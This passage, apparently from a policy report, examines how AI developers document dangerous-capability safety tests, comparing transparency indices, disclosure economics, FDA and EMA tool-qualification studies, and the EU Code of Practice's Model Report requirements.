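| Claude 4 | Subset of LAB-Bench (biology research tasks) | 11 of 23, the report's best |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology test; Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy | 5 of 19, the report's best |
| Best practice across all three | Highest grade on each criterion | 16 of 23, of which 8 in full |

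The totals in the table differ from STREAM's 28, probably because some criteria are alternatives, though the paper doesn't explain the difference. Three criteria apply if people graded the answers, and three others if a model did. Another three apply if the developer compared the tested model with human experts, and two others if it didn't. An evaluation with one kind of grader and a human comparison therefore has 23 applicable criteria. A multiple-choice test without a human comparison loses all six criteria on graders and the three on human comparison, which leaves 19, the total for the Gemini benchmarks.

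As Stelling and colleagues found for safety frameworks, developers could improve a good deal by copying one another. But no report met seven of the criteria even in part. Reed and colleagues single out three of these:

- a sample question from the benchmark
- a detailed account of how testers brought out the model's abilities
- the conditions that would have refuted the developer's conclusions.

The missing refutation conditions, meaning the results that would have changed a developer's conclusion, matter most for tracing decisions. Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark but didn't explain which combination of results would have changed its conclusion. OpenAI sets indicative thresholds in advance but has kept them internal. Reed and colleagues accept that developers may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole. They suggest that a developer publish an indicative set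 of worrying results beforehand, which it could revise as it learned more.

Even a clear result is hard to interpret without a sample question. For example, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 tied on Anthropic's private bioweapons questions. If the questions test recall of facts, the tie might only mean that the two models learned from similar material, but if the questions require planning, it would suggest that the models are equally able to help with a weapon. The report doesn't give enough detail to tell which interpretation is right.

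The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not how much the improvement mattered. Reed and colleagues looked up human experts' scores on the same six tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three, and on the others the difference was plausibly within the margin of error. The experts had taken a harder version of the virology test, so that comparison favors the model. The experts' scores were already public, and adding them would have taken Google little effort.

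This study covers only three reports, all from a single season and from companies that were among the most open. It also leaves out uplift trials and red-teaming, which seem to have mattered more than benchmarks for Opus 4. Reed and colleagues have the impression that reports have become more detailed over time, so the scores are a poor guide to reports from late 2026.

### How one test gave two answers

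The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity group SecureBio, consists of questions about what has gone wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI used a format where the model picks one correct answer from several, and according to the o3 report, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio later tested both models in the format it recommends, where the model has to select every correct answer. In that format, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%.

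Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may have reached its limit, so a better model could no longer score higher. OpenAI also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions, so the format may not explain the whole discrepancy.

The choice of format could change a developer's decision. Suppose a developer runs further biology tests only if the new model outperforms the last one. It would skip them if it used the easier format, where the two models score the same, but run them if it used the harder one, where the new model gets about a quarter more questions right.

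OpenAI stated which format it had used, and it can hardly be blamed for not mentioning that this departed from SecureBio's recommendation, which was published only after the o3 report. But it could have warned that the easier format might hide an improvement. It did clearly explain a similar change to ProtocolQA, which it had converted from multiple choice to open-ended questions.

### Later reviews and transparency indices

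Nobody seems to have published a STREAM grading of a 2026 report, though other reviewers have begun to compare recent ones. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes a review by the Centre for AI Security and Safety, part of the Norwegian research institute Simula. The centre compared the card's transparency and verifiability with those of four earlier Anthropic cards and others from OpenAI and Google. Free Systems' *Model Cards* turns 28 reports, most from 2026, into trading cards for comparison. It lists the GPT-6 Astra report at about 28,000 words. Missing items are hard to spot in a report that long, so a checklist is useful.

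The best-known measure of openness covers far more than safety tests. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose about their data, computing power, models and users. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still described the 2025 index as the current edition in October 2026.

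The fall is hard to interpret because the index changed. The 2025 edition had new indicators and new companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. In 2024 every company had to submit its own disclosures, and many revealed something new, but in 2025 the researchers had to collect the information themselves for six of the 13 companies. Still, some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed the computing power and energy used in training in 2024 but not in 2025.

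Wan and colleagues found that companies run many evaluations but seldom explain their methods well enough for outsiders to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. The 2023 and 2024 editions also covered how developers make release decisions, but a company could earn credit for describing its process in general terms, without linking any specific test to a specific release.

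Another index from the same month rated xAI very differently. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) used an automated process to grade the documentation of 50 models, for less than $3 in total, and placed xAI among the leading companies, at about 80%. They gave 45% of the weight to safety evaluation and critical risks, whereas Wan and colleagues gave much of theirs to data, computing power and use. A company's transparency score therefore means little unless the reader knows what the index counts. Mamirov and colleagues also found 947 different section titles across 105 documents, with information on use under 97 different labels. This variety makes it harder to tell whether an item is missing or just somewhere unexpected. Machine-readable formats could reduce the problem.

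The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, grades companies on their overall safety. In its summer 2026 index, it gave Anthropic a C+, gave OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each, and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause if their systems reached specified danger thresholds.

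### Late, missing and thin reports

Developers have released some models before publishing the reports on them. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, although it had promised the White House in 2023, and later an international summit in Seoul, that it would publish such information. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but didn't answer when asked whether the British or US government institutes had tested it. The version of the report that Reed and colleagues graded is dated 27 June, twelve weeks after Google first said a report was forthcoming.

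Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) report in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that when OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool powered by o3, it rated the model's risk as "medium" and promised to publish a system card later. They found no reported safety evaluation for DeepSeek's R1.

Other reports mention tests but give no results. Meta's report on Llama 4 mentions evaluations, some designed by experts, of whether the model could help malicious actors plan or carry out attacks. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that the report doesn't describe the methods or scope of these evaluations. For the earlier Llama 3.1, Meta wrote that it had detected no "meaningful uplift", but gave little to support the claim.

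These cases all date from 2025 or earlier, and developers may have improved since. Google and Meta let readers know that they had run tests, so anyone could ask for the results. But with R1, readers couldn't tell whether DeepSeek had run any.

### When silence gives a developer away

Since the early 1980s, economists have studied a similar problem in which a seller knows how good its product is and can prove it, but doesn't have to. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed why even sellers of poor products may end up revealing the truth.

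Suppose that every developer runs the same safety test and everyone knows this. Results are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and higher is safer. If nobody publishes, readers assume that each model scored the average, 0.5. Any developer that scored higher will then publish to get credit for it. Readers now know that the silent developers scored below 0.5, so they lower their guess to 0.25, and developers that scored between 0.25 and 0.5 gain by publishing too. The guess then drops to 0.125, and this continues until every developer that scored above zero has published.

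The argument fails if readers don't know which developers ran the test, because a developer that withholds a poor result then looks the same as one that has no result. Ronald Dye analysed this case in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985).

Suppose that only a share p of developers ran the test, and that the others can't prove they didn't. Developers that scored below some threshold t keep quiet. The silent group consists of the untested, a share 1 − p with an average of 0.5 (what they would have scored), and those hiding a poor result, a share pt with an average of t/2. The average result of a silent developer is therefore

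m = [(1 − p) × 1/2 + pt × t/2] / [(1 − p) + pt]

A developer publishes if its result is better than m, the result readers would otherwise assume. One that scored exactly t gains nothing either way, so m = t. Substituting t for m and rearranging gives pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0, and the positive solution is

t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p

| Share that ran the test (p) | Results hidden below (t) | Developers hiding a result, as a share of all | Developers hiding a result, as a share of the silent |
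|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 21% | 29% |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 22% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 9% | 90% |

As p nears 1, t falls towards 0 and the model gives the same answer as Grossman and Milgrom.

If half the developers run the test, one that scored 0.35 will not report its result, and readers will assume a score of 0.41. This hurts developers that didn't run the test, because readers assume 0.41 for them too, although they would have scored 0.5 on average.

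More testing can lead to more hiding. When the share of developers who have tested (p) rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the share hiding a result grows from 21% to 25%. More developers then have a bad result to hide, and enough others are still untested that staying silent doesn't give it away.

Now suppose someone publishes a list of who ran the test, with no scores. The developers on the list are in the position that Grossman and Milgrom described, so all but the worst will publish their scores. Those not on it are assumed to have the average score, 0.5. Knowing which tests developers ran therefore matters even if the scores are private. Where a developer can't publish a score for security reasons, a regulator or an outside evaluator can still use the list to work out what to ask for.

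An external evaluator can have the same effect by publishing its own report, because readers then know the test took place even if the developer doesn't mention it. SecureBio has published reports on some of its pre-release assessments, including one on GPT-5.5, and plans to continue when it considers this necessary for transparency and integrity.

### Where the model fits badly

The result depends on several assumptions, and safety reports strain most of them.

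The model assumes that developers lose nothing by publishing. Suppose instead that everyone is known to have run the test, but publishing lowers a developer's payoff by c, perhaps because rivals learn from the details. Developers that scored below t stay silent, and their average score is t/2. A developer that scored t is indifferent between publishing and staying silent when t − c = t/2, so t = 2c. If c is 0.1, results below 0.2 stay hidden, although everyone knows that they exist. A list of tests would then lead developers to publish only some of the missing results.

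The model also assumes that a published result is true and has one clear meaning. As the virology test shows, a developer can sometimes choose between formats that give different impressions, so it could publish a result and still conceal bad news.

Readers must also notice what is missing and think less of the developer for it. Most customers probably don't read a 28,000-word report, let alone look for gaps in it. Wan and colleagues scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI), and all five placed in the middle of their index. They suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to be highly transparent. This is consistent with readers penalizing only obvious omissions.

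Another assumption is that a developer's decision to run the test doesn't depend on the result it expects. A developer that fears a bad result may not run the test, and publishing a list would make skipping it more tempting, since only the developers on the list come under pressure. A developer that had already named the test in its safety framework would find it harder to skip the test unnoticed.

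Not every developer wants to look as safe as possible on every test. A high score on a hacking benchmark is worrying for safety but may impress investors and customers, so developers publish some worrying results because they are good for business. They may also publish such results for other reasons. Anthropic published the scores that put Claude Opus 4.6 over a threshold for automated research, although it didn't rely on them.

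The model therefore can't be used to prove that a particular developer withheld results because they were poor. If the model described the world exactly, readers should assume that Meta's unpublished Llama 4 results were poor, but Meta might have withheld them because they contained dangerous details or because nobody there saw a need to write them up.

### Good reasons to leave things out

The strongest reason for leaving details out is that some would help an attacker. A test question about making a pathogen more infectious can teach the reader something, and so can a good answer. A full account of how testers got past the safeguards would show others how to do the same. STREAM's example of a redacted question blacks out the pathogen, the genetic change and the protocol, but still shows the type of task, the length of the answer and how difficult the question was compared with the rest.

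Developers also keep benchmarks private to prevent contamination, which happens when later models learn the answers. But as Reed and colleagues argue, publishing one question out of many carries much less risk and still gives readers a sense of the test.

Developers may also leave out a test because it has become too easy to be informative. If every recent model gets nearly full marks, readers learn little from another such score. They also learn little from a human comparison once older models have far surpassed the experts. STREAM allows developers to leave out the human comparison for this reason if they say so and offer another point of reference. Dropping an easy test without explanation is less defensible, because readers may wonder whether the developer stopped running it or withheld unfavorable results.

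Another reason is lack of time. Safety teams write these reports on commercial schedules, often with contributions from several groups and outside firms. McCaslin and colleagues tried to limit the work needed to meet their reporting criteria. They wrote sample answers for every criterion, found that a few sentences were enough for many of them, and supplied a three-page template. Some items would still take real work, such as recruiting experts for a human comparison.

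Developers may have other priorities. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) drew on interviews with developers and found that companies often put off disclosing information such as data sources and training costs unless doing so helps sell the product or satisfy a regulator. Much the same could be true of safety tests.

These reasons don't explain every gap. A developer could take a few minutes to write down how many questions a test had, how many days passed between the results and the launch, and whether the safety team had an internal dispute. These details wouldn't help an attacker or give a future model anything to learn. Most items in the interpretation category are like this. Developers that omit them are more likely to be avoiding embarrassment or legal exposure, or may never have thought that anyone wanted to know.

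A developer with a good reason for an omission can usually state it. TAIRC's *What an Accessible AI Transparency Report Should Look Like* recommends writing "not evaluated" or "unknown" where there is no evidence, so that readers don't mistake missing evidence for a good result. For withheld material, it recommends naming the general category, giving the reason, describing how the material was reviewed, and explaining how the omission limits outside checks. This editorial advice is untested, but it addresses the ambiguity in Dye's model, at least if readers can trust a developer's statement that it didn't run a test.

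### Results with and without safeguards

Many reports give results for the model only with safeguards or only without them. Testing without safeguards, often on a version trained to refuse very little, shows what the model is able to do. Testing the version customers will get shows what it will help them with. Bowen and colleagues argue that developers should run both kinds of test and report the results.

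They illustrated the point with four models that are now old. They couldn't get versions without safeguards, so they measured chemical knowledge with questions mild enough not to trigger a refusal. They then rewrote the questions as requests an attacker might make and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Correct answers on chemistry questions | Dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
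| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 look equally risky if only knowledge is measured. o1 looks similar to Gemini 1.5 Pro when only compliance is measured, but a user who got past o1's safeguards would have access to much more knowledge than Gemini 1.5 Pro could provide. Bowen and colleagues set illustrative thresholds of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, and only GPT-4o exceeded both. They stress that the thresholds are arbitrary and that this was not a formal safety assessment.

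Results with and without safeguards can inform different choices. The result without safeguards can help a developer decide how strong the safeguards need to be and how carefully to guard the model against theft. It is also more relevant if the developer plans to let anyone download the model, since users can then remove many of the safeguards. The result with safeguards can help the developer decide whether they are good enough for a release to customers. In early 2025, Bowen and colleagues found that OpenAI had reported both for o1, Anthropic only results from low-refusal versions of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models, and Google only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5. Readers of those reports could have linked only some of these choices to test results.

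Refusals can also make a model's test score understate its ability. SecureBio found that Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in some of its biology tests, and it corrects for this when comparing models. Suppose a model refuses 60 questions out of 100 and gets 32 of the other 40 right. Its raw score is 32%, but it was right on 80% of the questions it answered. The 80% figure is closer to what an attacker could get by defeating the refusals, though it is too high if the refused questions were harder.

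A model can score higher with its safeguards on than with them removed. OpenAI's o1 did so on two chemical and biological tests, and McCaslin and colleagues suspect that training a model not to refuse can damage its abilities. A developer that tested only the version without safeguards would then underestimate the model it was about to release. STREAM therefore requires a report to state which safeguards were on during each test and whether the testers tried to get past them, and it gives full credit for describing how hard they tried.

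## How does medicine find out whether approved methods are used?

Drug regulators publish their own reviews of the medicines they approve, and researchers have searched these reviews to find out which approved measurement tools were used. They found few uses, and several came before the regulator had approved the tool. AI developers write the reports on their own safety tests and choose what goes into them, and nobody seems to have made even a limited count like this for AI safety evaluations.

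### How FDA approves a measurement tool

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. A company seeking approval has to measure its medicine's effects, perhaps with a blood test or a questionnaire about breathlessness. FDA reviews some of these tools separately from any one medicine and calls its approval of a tool "qualification". Most of the tools it reviews this way are either biomarkers, which are measurable characteristics of the body such as the level of a protein, or clinical outcome assessments, which measure how patients feel and function.

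Under FDA's *Qualification Process for Drug Development Tools* (2020), drug developers and reviewers can rely on a qualified tool to be interpreted and applied in a specific way within a stated context of use. Any company may then use the tool in that context to support an application for any drug. The context can be narrow. In FDA's public list, *Qualified Clinical Outcome Assessments (COA)*, one depression questionnaire is qualified for adult outpatients who had a major depressive episode in the last six months and score above 18 on an older scale, so its qualification would not cover a trial in hospital patients.

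The tool's developer has to get through three stages:

| Stage | What the tool's developer submits | FDA's target for its review |
|---|---|---|
| Letter of intent | The tool, the need for it and the proposed context of use | 3 months |
| Qualification plan | Existing data, gaps in knowledge and plans for filling them | 6 months |
| Full qualification package | Detailed studies, analyses and usually data on individual subjects | 10 months |

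The targets add up to 19 months, but FDA starts counting at each stage only once it judges the submission complete, and the developer may need years between stages to collect data. The law doesn't hold FDA to any deadline, as AgencyIQ's *With new incubator, FDA aims to bolster biomarker capabilities* points out.

Qualification is voluntary. A company can use an unqualified tool if the FDA division reviewing its medicine agrees, so a count of qualified tools leaves out many of the tools companies use. FDA can modify or rescind a qualification if new information casts doubt on it.

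### Seven tools and eleven medicines

Yang, Bousnina and colleagues (2025), in *Has FDA's Drug Development Tools Qualification Program Improved Drug Development?*, looked for qualified outcome assessments in drug approvals. They searched FDA's published reviews and medicines' prescribing information (labels) for the tools' names as given on FDA's website.

By 10 October 2024, FDA's website listed 86 outcome assessments that developers had submitted. Only eight had completed the final stage, where FDA qualified seven and rejected one. Qualification took six years on average, and FDA missed its targets in 28 of the 60 reviews that Yang and colleagues could time.

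Three of the seven qualified tools appeared in the reviews of 11 medicines. The Kansas City Cardiomyopathy Questionnaire (KCCQ), for heart failure, appeared in eight. EXACT, a questionnaire about flare-ups of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), appeared in three, and E-RS, a related questionnaire, appeared in one of those three. The other four tools, for asthma, depression, lung cancer and irritable bowel syndrome, appeared in none.

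None of the 11 medicines had a qualified tool as a primary endpoint, the measure that a trial's designers choose in advance as the main test of whether the medicine works. The tools served as secondary endpoints, which supply supporting evidence, or exploratory ones, which mostly suggest ideas for later research. A primary endpoint is a drug trial's closest equivalent to a "decisive" evaluation, because a medicine that fails on it usually has difficulty getting approved. Yang and colleagues therefore have evidence that the FDA considered the tools, but not that any of them was decisive in an approval.

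FDA's terms for qualifying the tools explain much of this. In its letters, FDA qualified them for "exploratory use" and asked for more work on how well they measure. When the company behind one COPD medicine asked about using EXACT as a secondary endpoint, FDA replied that it was best used as an exploratory one. Yet St George's Respiratory Questionnaire, which FDA had not qualified, appeared on the labels of all three medicines that used EXACT. Yang and colleagues could trace the exchange because FDA had published its correspondence with the company. Outsiders rarely see similar correspondence about an AI model, in which a reviewer explains how much to rely on a test.

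Yang and colleagues conclude that the programme has done little to bring qualified tools into drug development. They are affiliated with Howard University and Genentech, a drug company, and drug companies would benefit from faster reviews and firmer commitments from the FDA. Their conclusion is less certain than their counts, which anyone can check against public documents.

We can't tell whether 11 is a small number, because the study doesn't say how many medicines FDA approved for each disease or how many used unqualified tools. The four unused tools may also have been too new. FDA qualified them between November 2017 and December 2020, and a company that then designed a trial around one of them could easily have still been waiting for approval in October 2024.

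The search also covered only approved medicines, so it would have missed any that failed to get approval because of poor questionnaire scores. The bias in AI is roughly the opposite, because developers explain restrictions more fully than ordinary releases.

### A questionnaire that was popular before its approval

KCCQ asks patients about their symptoms, their physical and social limitations and their quality of life. Its developers published it in 2000, and FDA received it for qualification in December 2015 and qualified it on 9 April 2020. By the dates that Yang and colleagues give, half of the eight medicines came first:

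| Medicine | Year | Role of KCCQ | On the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacubitril/valsartan | 2015 | Exploratory | No |
| Ivabradine | 2015 | Secondary | No |
| Tafamidis meglumine | 2019 | Secondary | Yes |
| Dapagliflozin | 2020, before qualification | Secondary | No |
| Vericiguat | 2021 | Exploratory | No |
| Empagliflozin | 2022 | Exploratory | No |
| Mavacamten | 2022 | Secondary | Yes |
| Sotagliflozin | 2023 | Secondary | Yes |

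KCCQ appeared in four reviews in roughly the five years before it was qualified and in four in the four and a half years after. It was a secondary endpoint in three of the earlier reviews and two of the later ones. There is no sign here that qualification made the questionnaire more widely used or more important, though the numbers are too small to rule out an effect.

Qualification may not have influenced even the later four. Trials take years, so the company developing vericiguat, which reached the market in 2021, almost certainly chose its endpoints before April 2020. Years of use in trials may also have helped produce the evidence that FDA needed to qualify the questionnaire.

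The same mistake would be easy to make with AI. Suppose a government institute approved a biology benchmark that eight of twelve developers already ran, and a year later nine ran it. A report that nine developers "use the approved benchmark" would be accurate, but at most one could have started because of the approval. Finding this out would require counting users before the approval as well as after.

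FDA has also approved KCCQ on two sets of terms. Its centre for medical devices qualified the questionnaire as a primary or secondary endpoint in device trials, while its drug centres asked for further work. A record that said only "approved by FDA" would omit this difference.

FDA's official statistics don't help with any of these questions. The 21st Century Cures Act, which put the programme into law in 2016, required one report on the programme's first five years. The report had to cover the requests submitted, the requests accepted, those that involved outside experts, the plans and packages submitted, and the tools qualified, but not whether anyone had used the tools. FDA's *21st Century Cures Act Report Regarding the Qualification Process under Section 507* lists four qualified outcome assessments and leaves out KCCQ, the most widely used tool, although FDA qualified it during the period.

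### Biomarkers in the United States and Europe

In *Hurry Up and Wait*, a study for the advocacy group Friends of Cancer Research, Collins, Allen and colleagues (2025) examined FDA's biomarker programme. By 1 July 2025, FDA had accepted 61 projects and qualified eight biomarkers. About half of the accepted projects had not got past the letter of intent. The median review took six months for a letter of intent, double FDA's target, and 14 months for a qualification plan, more than double the target. These comparisons make FDA look slower than it would by its own measure, because Collins and colleagues counted from the day of submission, while FDA counts from the day it judges a submission complete.

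FDA qualified three more biomarkers late in 2025:

- an enzyme that helps detect liver injury, which C-Path (2025), the nonprofit behind the project, announced in November
- AIM-NASH, which FDA (2025) describes as the first AI drug development tool it has qualified, and which helps pathologists score liver biopsies
- bone density as a stand-in for fractures in osteoporosis trials, according to ASBMR's *FDA Qualifies First Surrogate Endpoint for Use in Osteoporosis Clinical Trials* (2025).

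*FDA Updates DDT Metrics* (Deo, 2026) reported an overall total of 22 tools, with 160 projects in development, as of 31 July 2026. Ten of the 22 were outcome assessments, three more than in Yang and colleagues' count. But Collins and colleagues measured how many biomarkers FDA approved, not how many trials or applications used them. The twice-yearly figures from FDA (2026) don't measure use either.

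Staff at the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the European Union, searched ClinicalTrials.gov, a public US register of trials, for biomarkers that the agency had qualified. They also checked whether each trial used the biomarker in the approved way (Hendrikse, Llinares Garcia and colleagues, 2022, *Biomarkers in Medicines Development*).

In April 2011, EMA qualified a combination of two protein measurements in spinal fluid, low amyloid beta and high tau, as a sign that people with mild cognitive impairment were likely to develop dementia. Hendrikse and colleagues found 28 Alzheimer's trials that used these proteins to select patients, 26 of which began after EMA's opinion. Only six used the qualified combination. Thirteen used a ratio between the proteins, which EMA had discussed but not qualified, and others used just one of the two measurements. The paper gives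 the six as a share of all 28 trials in one place and of the later 26 in another. The number of trials that used the biomarker after the opinion is therefore 26 if any use of these proteins counts, and at most six if only the qualified combination counts.

EMA was partly responsible, because its opinion never specified how low or high the levels had to be. A biomarker may be scientifically valid outside its approved context, as Hendrikse and colleagues note, so the other 20 or so trials weren't necessarily badly designed. But EMA's opinion couldn't justify their use of the biomarker.

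EMA had also qualified kidney size, in combination with the patient's age and kidney function, to predict decline in an inherited kidney disease. Hendrikse and colleagues found eight trials that used kidney size, but none combined it with the other factors. They regard the use of qualified biomarkers as evidence of the programme's positive impact. However, the company that asked EMA to qualify the spinal-fluid test had already begun a trial with similar criteria in 2009, so here too some of the use came before the approval.

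The American count shrinks under the same test. FDA publicly lists EXACT's context of use as trials of antimicrobial drugs for bacterial flare-ups. The three medicines that Yang and colleagues counted for EXACT are inhaled COPD treatments, not antimicrobials, so they seem to fall outside that context. One of them also used E-RS and appears to fit its context, so it stays in the count. Removing the other two lowers the count from 11 medicines to nine, and removing the four that used KCCQ before it was qualified lowers it to five.

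An entry on ClinicalTrials.gov shows that researchers planned to use a biomarker, while an FDA review can show how the decision-makers interpreted the result. Hendrikse and colleagues recognize this difference and suggest assessing how qualified biomarkers affect the evaluation of applications to sell medicines.

### Alternatives to animal tests

US agencies also accept some laboratory and computer methods in place of animal tests, but they have struggled to find out how often companies use them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Animal Use in Research* (2019) that agencies had promoted alternatives without routinely measuring their progress, and recommended that they develop ways to measure it.

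Counting animals would be a poor way to find out whether approved methods are used. Federal statistics under the Animal Welfare Act exclude rats and mice bred for research, so a company could replace thousands of mice without changing the official total. Even a complete count could fall just because companies were testing fewer products.

Newer FDA figures also cover applications for approval. The agency's ISTAND programme takes tools that don't fit the older categories. Three FDA officials, Reasner, Sekar and Bent (2026), presented figures for it in *Update on FDA's COA Qualification Program, ISTAND Program, and Patient-Focused Drug Development*. Alternatives to animal tests made up 62 of 97 submissions (64%). By 8 April 2026, FDA had accepted 18 letters of intent and three qualification plans across all types of tool. According to Deo, the programme had not qualified any tools by the end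 of July, so it had none whose use could be counted.

### What trial registers reveal about missing results

Readers can also use registers to find trials whose results were never published. Since 2007, US law has required the organizations behind many trials to register them on ClinicalTrials.gov and report the results there, generally within a year of finishing the main measurements. Registration normally comes before the results, so there is a record of the trial even if its results never appear.

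DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre tested how well this works in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020). Of 4,209 trials that were due to report results, 41% reported on time and 64% reported at all. The register let them identify about 1,500 trials with overdue results, which would have been very hard without it. But it did not make the organizations behind those trials publish, although the law allows daily fines for those that don't. In Grossman and Milgrom's models, nearly everyone publishes once readers know that a result exists. Perhaps these organizations didn't because few doctors or patients check the register.

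Regulators' files can also reveal what the missing results were. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared FDA's reviews of 74 antidepressant trials with the journal articles about them. FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive, and only three were published as FDA had judged them. Journal readers would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, while FDA judged 51% positive.

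A register of AI evaluations could let outsiders name missing results, as DeVito and colleagues did in medicine. To repeat Turner's comparison, they would also need an independent body that had seen all the results and published its own judgement of them.

### What made counting possible, and what AI lacks

Yang and colleagues could do their study from public sources because FDA publishes a list of named tools. KCCQ has its own project number, and the companies that use it call it by the same name, so a keyword search finds it. FDA's *List of Qualified Biomarkers* describes a public database searchable by disease, stage and status, and the Cures Act requires FDA to update the information twice a year. AI has many named benchmarks but no list of approved ones, since no public body appears to approve them. Benchmark names are also less reliable, because the same name can refer to different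 tests. OpenAI ran both ProtocolQA and the Virology Capabilities Test in formats that differed from those their creators used or recommended, so a search for either name would mix results from different tests.

Hendrikse and colleagues could separate six trials from 26 because the context of use was stated. AI has almost nothing comparable. A developer may publish the score at which it would worry, but it sets that rule itself and only for its own models. For most benchmarks, an outsider could count the safety reports that mention the test but could not tell which of those uses were appropriate.

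AI is most like medicine in having public documents to search, since safety reports can also be searched by keyword. The main difference is that FDA reviewers write the medical documents, while AI developers write their own safety reports. The reviewers examine a company's data, can refuse approval and sometimes publish their disagreements with the company. AI developers mostly describe their own reasoning and decide whether to mention a dispute.

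The comparison with medicine also has limits. FDA typically approves dozens of new medicines a year from many companies, whereas Stelling and colleagues found only twelve AI developers with safety frameworks to grade. A researcher could therefore read every safety report in full rather than rely on a keyword search. But one company that releases models often could dominate the totals, and a change in its practices could look like an industry trend.

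AI tests also go out of date much faster, because models get better at them. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, outgrew most of Anthropic's automated research tasks. KCCQ is still useful 25 years after its publication, since patients don't get better at filling it in as medicine advances. If a benchmark took six years to approve, the average for FDA's outcome assessments, it would probably be useless by the time it was approved. A reviewing body might do better to approve a procedure for writing and replacing the questions than a fixed set.

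The most important difference is that drug companies need permission to sell. FDA's reviews exist because FDA has to decide whether to grant it, and a company has a reason to choose a qualified tool because FDA has already accepted it for that context. Even with this incentive, Yang and colleagues found only 11 medicines. An AI developer that ran an approved test would have no such assurance unless a law, a contract or a major customer gave the result some weight.

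## What do laws and agreements make developers record?

A growing number of laws make AI developers in the European Union and the United States document their safety tests, although these developers, unlike drug companies, don't need a regulator's permission to release a product. The EU's rules require the most, because developers that sign up to them must explain to a regulator how they decided to release each model. Even these developers don't have to say which test results would have led to a different decision, so no regulator could reliably count how many release decisions depended on a particular testing method.

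### The EU's Model Report

The EU's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. Developers can help show they meet these duties by signing the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Its safety and security chapter commits signatories to writing a Model Report before they put a model on the EU market. They must normally give the AI Office access to the report by launch, and may redact only what national security laws require them to.

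One part of the report covers the reasons for proceeding. In it, the developer has to:

- justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable, including the safety margin it allowed
- give the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
- describe how it decided to go ahead, including whether outsiders such as governments influenced the decision, and whether and how independent evaluators did.

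An honest description of the decision could show that the developer considered a result and cited it as a reason. It could also show which decisions came before the tests. Anthropic planned stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 before it had the model's results, and omitting that plan would make the description misleading. But the wording is stricter about outsiders' tests than about the developer's own. If an external evaluator took part, the developer has to explain whether and how the findings mattered to the decision. For the developer's own virology benchmark, it might be enough to write that executives had reviewed the evidence.

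The conditions in the second item resemble the refutation conditions that STREAM calls for. However, the Code's conditions determine when a developer has to update its report, so they mainly concern later events, such as giving the model new tools. A developer could list several of them without mentioning that a score of 60% on its biology test would have stopped the launch.

The AI Office can learn more from the developer's risk tiers. Signatories must define these tiers in measurable terms, based mainly on what a model can do, and may release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Otherwise, they must take steps such as restricting the model or adding safeguards, and then assess it again. Suppose a framework sets the next tier at an uplift of 30 percentage points among novices, and a trial finds 12. The Office could infer that a result of 35 would probably have led to further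 steps.

That inference is safer if the developer set the tier before it saw the result. A developer writing its first framework can finalize it as late as two weeks before launch, when it may already know the result. Later changes to the framework are easier to spot because every update needs a version number, a date and an explanation.

The Model Report must also contain all evaluation results relevant to the model's risks and describe the tasks, the scoring, the elicitation and any comparison with human performance. The developer adds at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office should therefore receive much of what Reed and colleagues found missing from public reports. If the Office believes a developer is acting in good faith, it may accept the full report up to 15 business days late. The developer still has to send an interim version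 without delay, with its reasons for proceeding, but can leave the test results for the full report.

Signatories must keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations, with the results, for at least ten years after launch. They must also keep track of their "key decisions" about risk and show them to the AI Office on request. It is unclear how long they must keep these records, because the ten-year rule comes before the passage on key decisions, which sets no period of its own. Developers don't have to keep the records in one place. They may compile them when the Office asks, perhaps years later, from emails and minutes written for other purposes.

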